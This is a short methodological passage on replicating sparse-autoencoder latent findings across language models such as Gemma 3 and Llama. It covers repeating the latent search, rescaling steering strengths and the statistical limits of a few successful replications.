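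Replicating a finding on a second model can show that it isn't a quirk of the first. Another size of Gemma 3 is the easiest choice, but models in one family share much of their design and training, so they may share quirks too. An unrelated model, such as Llama, is a stricter test. Testing several sizes can also reveal a trend. If removing a latent eliminates 40% of warnings in the 1B model, 25% in the 4B and 10% in the 12B, the effect is real in all three, but the student has little reason to expect it in a frontier model.

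The student can't look up the same latent number in the second model, because that model has a different dictionary. They should repeat the search with the same prompts, the same rule for choosing a latent and the same test. They also need to rescale steering strengths to the length of the new model's activations. If the student adjusts the selection rule until the second model agrees with the first, the agreement is much weaker evidence.

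A few successful replications support only a modest generalisation. If a finding holds in a share p of all models, the chance that it holds in all n models a student draws at random is pⁿ. With two successes out of two, the 95% lower limit on p is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and with four out of four it is 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47. Four successes are therefore compatible with a finding that fails in half of all models. Real samples are less informative because students choose small, open models that already have SAEs, and testing any number of those cannot replace a test on a large model that reasons at length.
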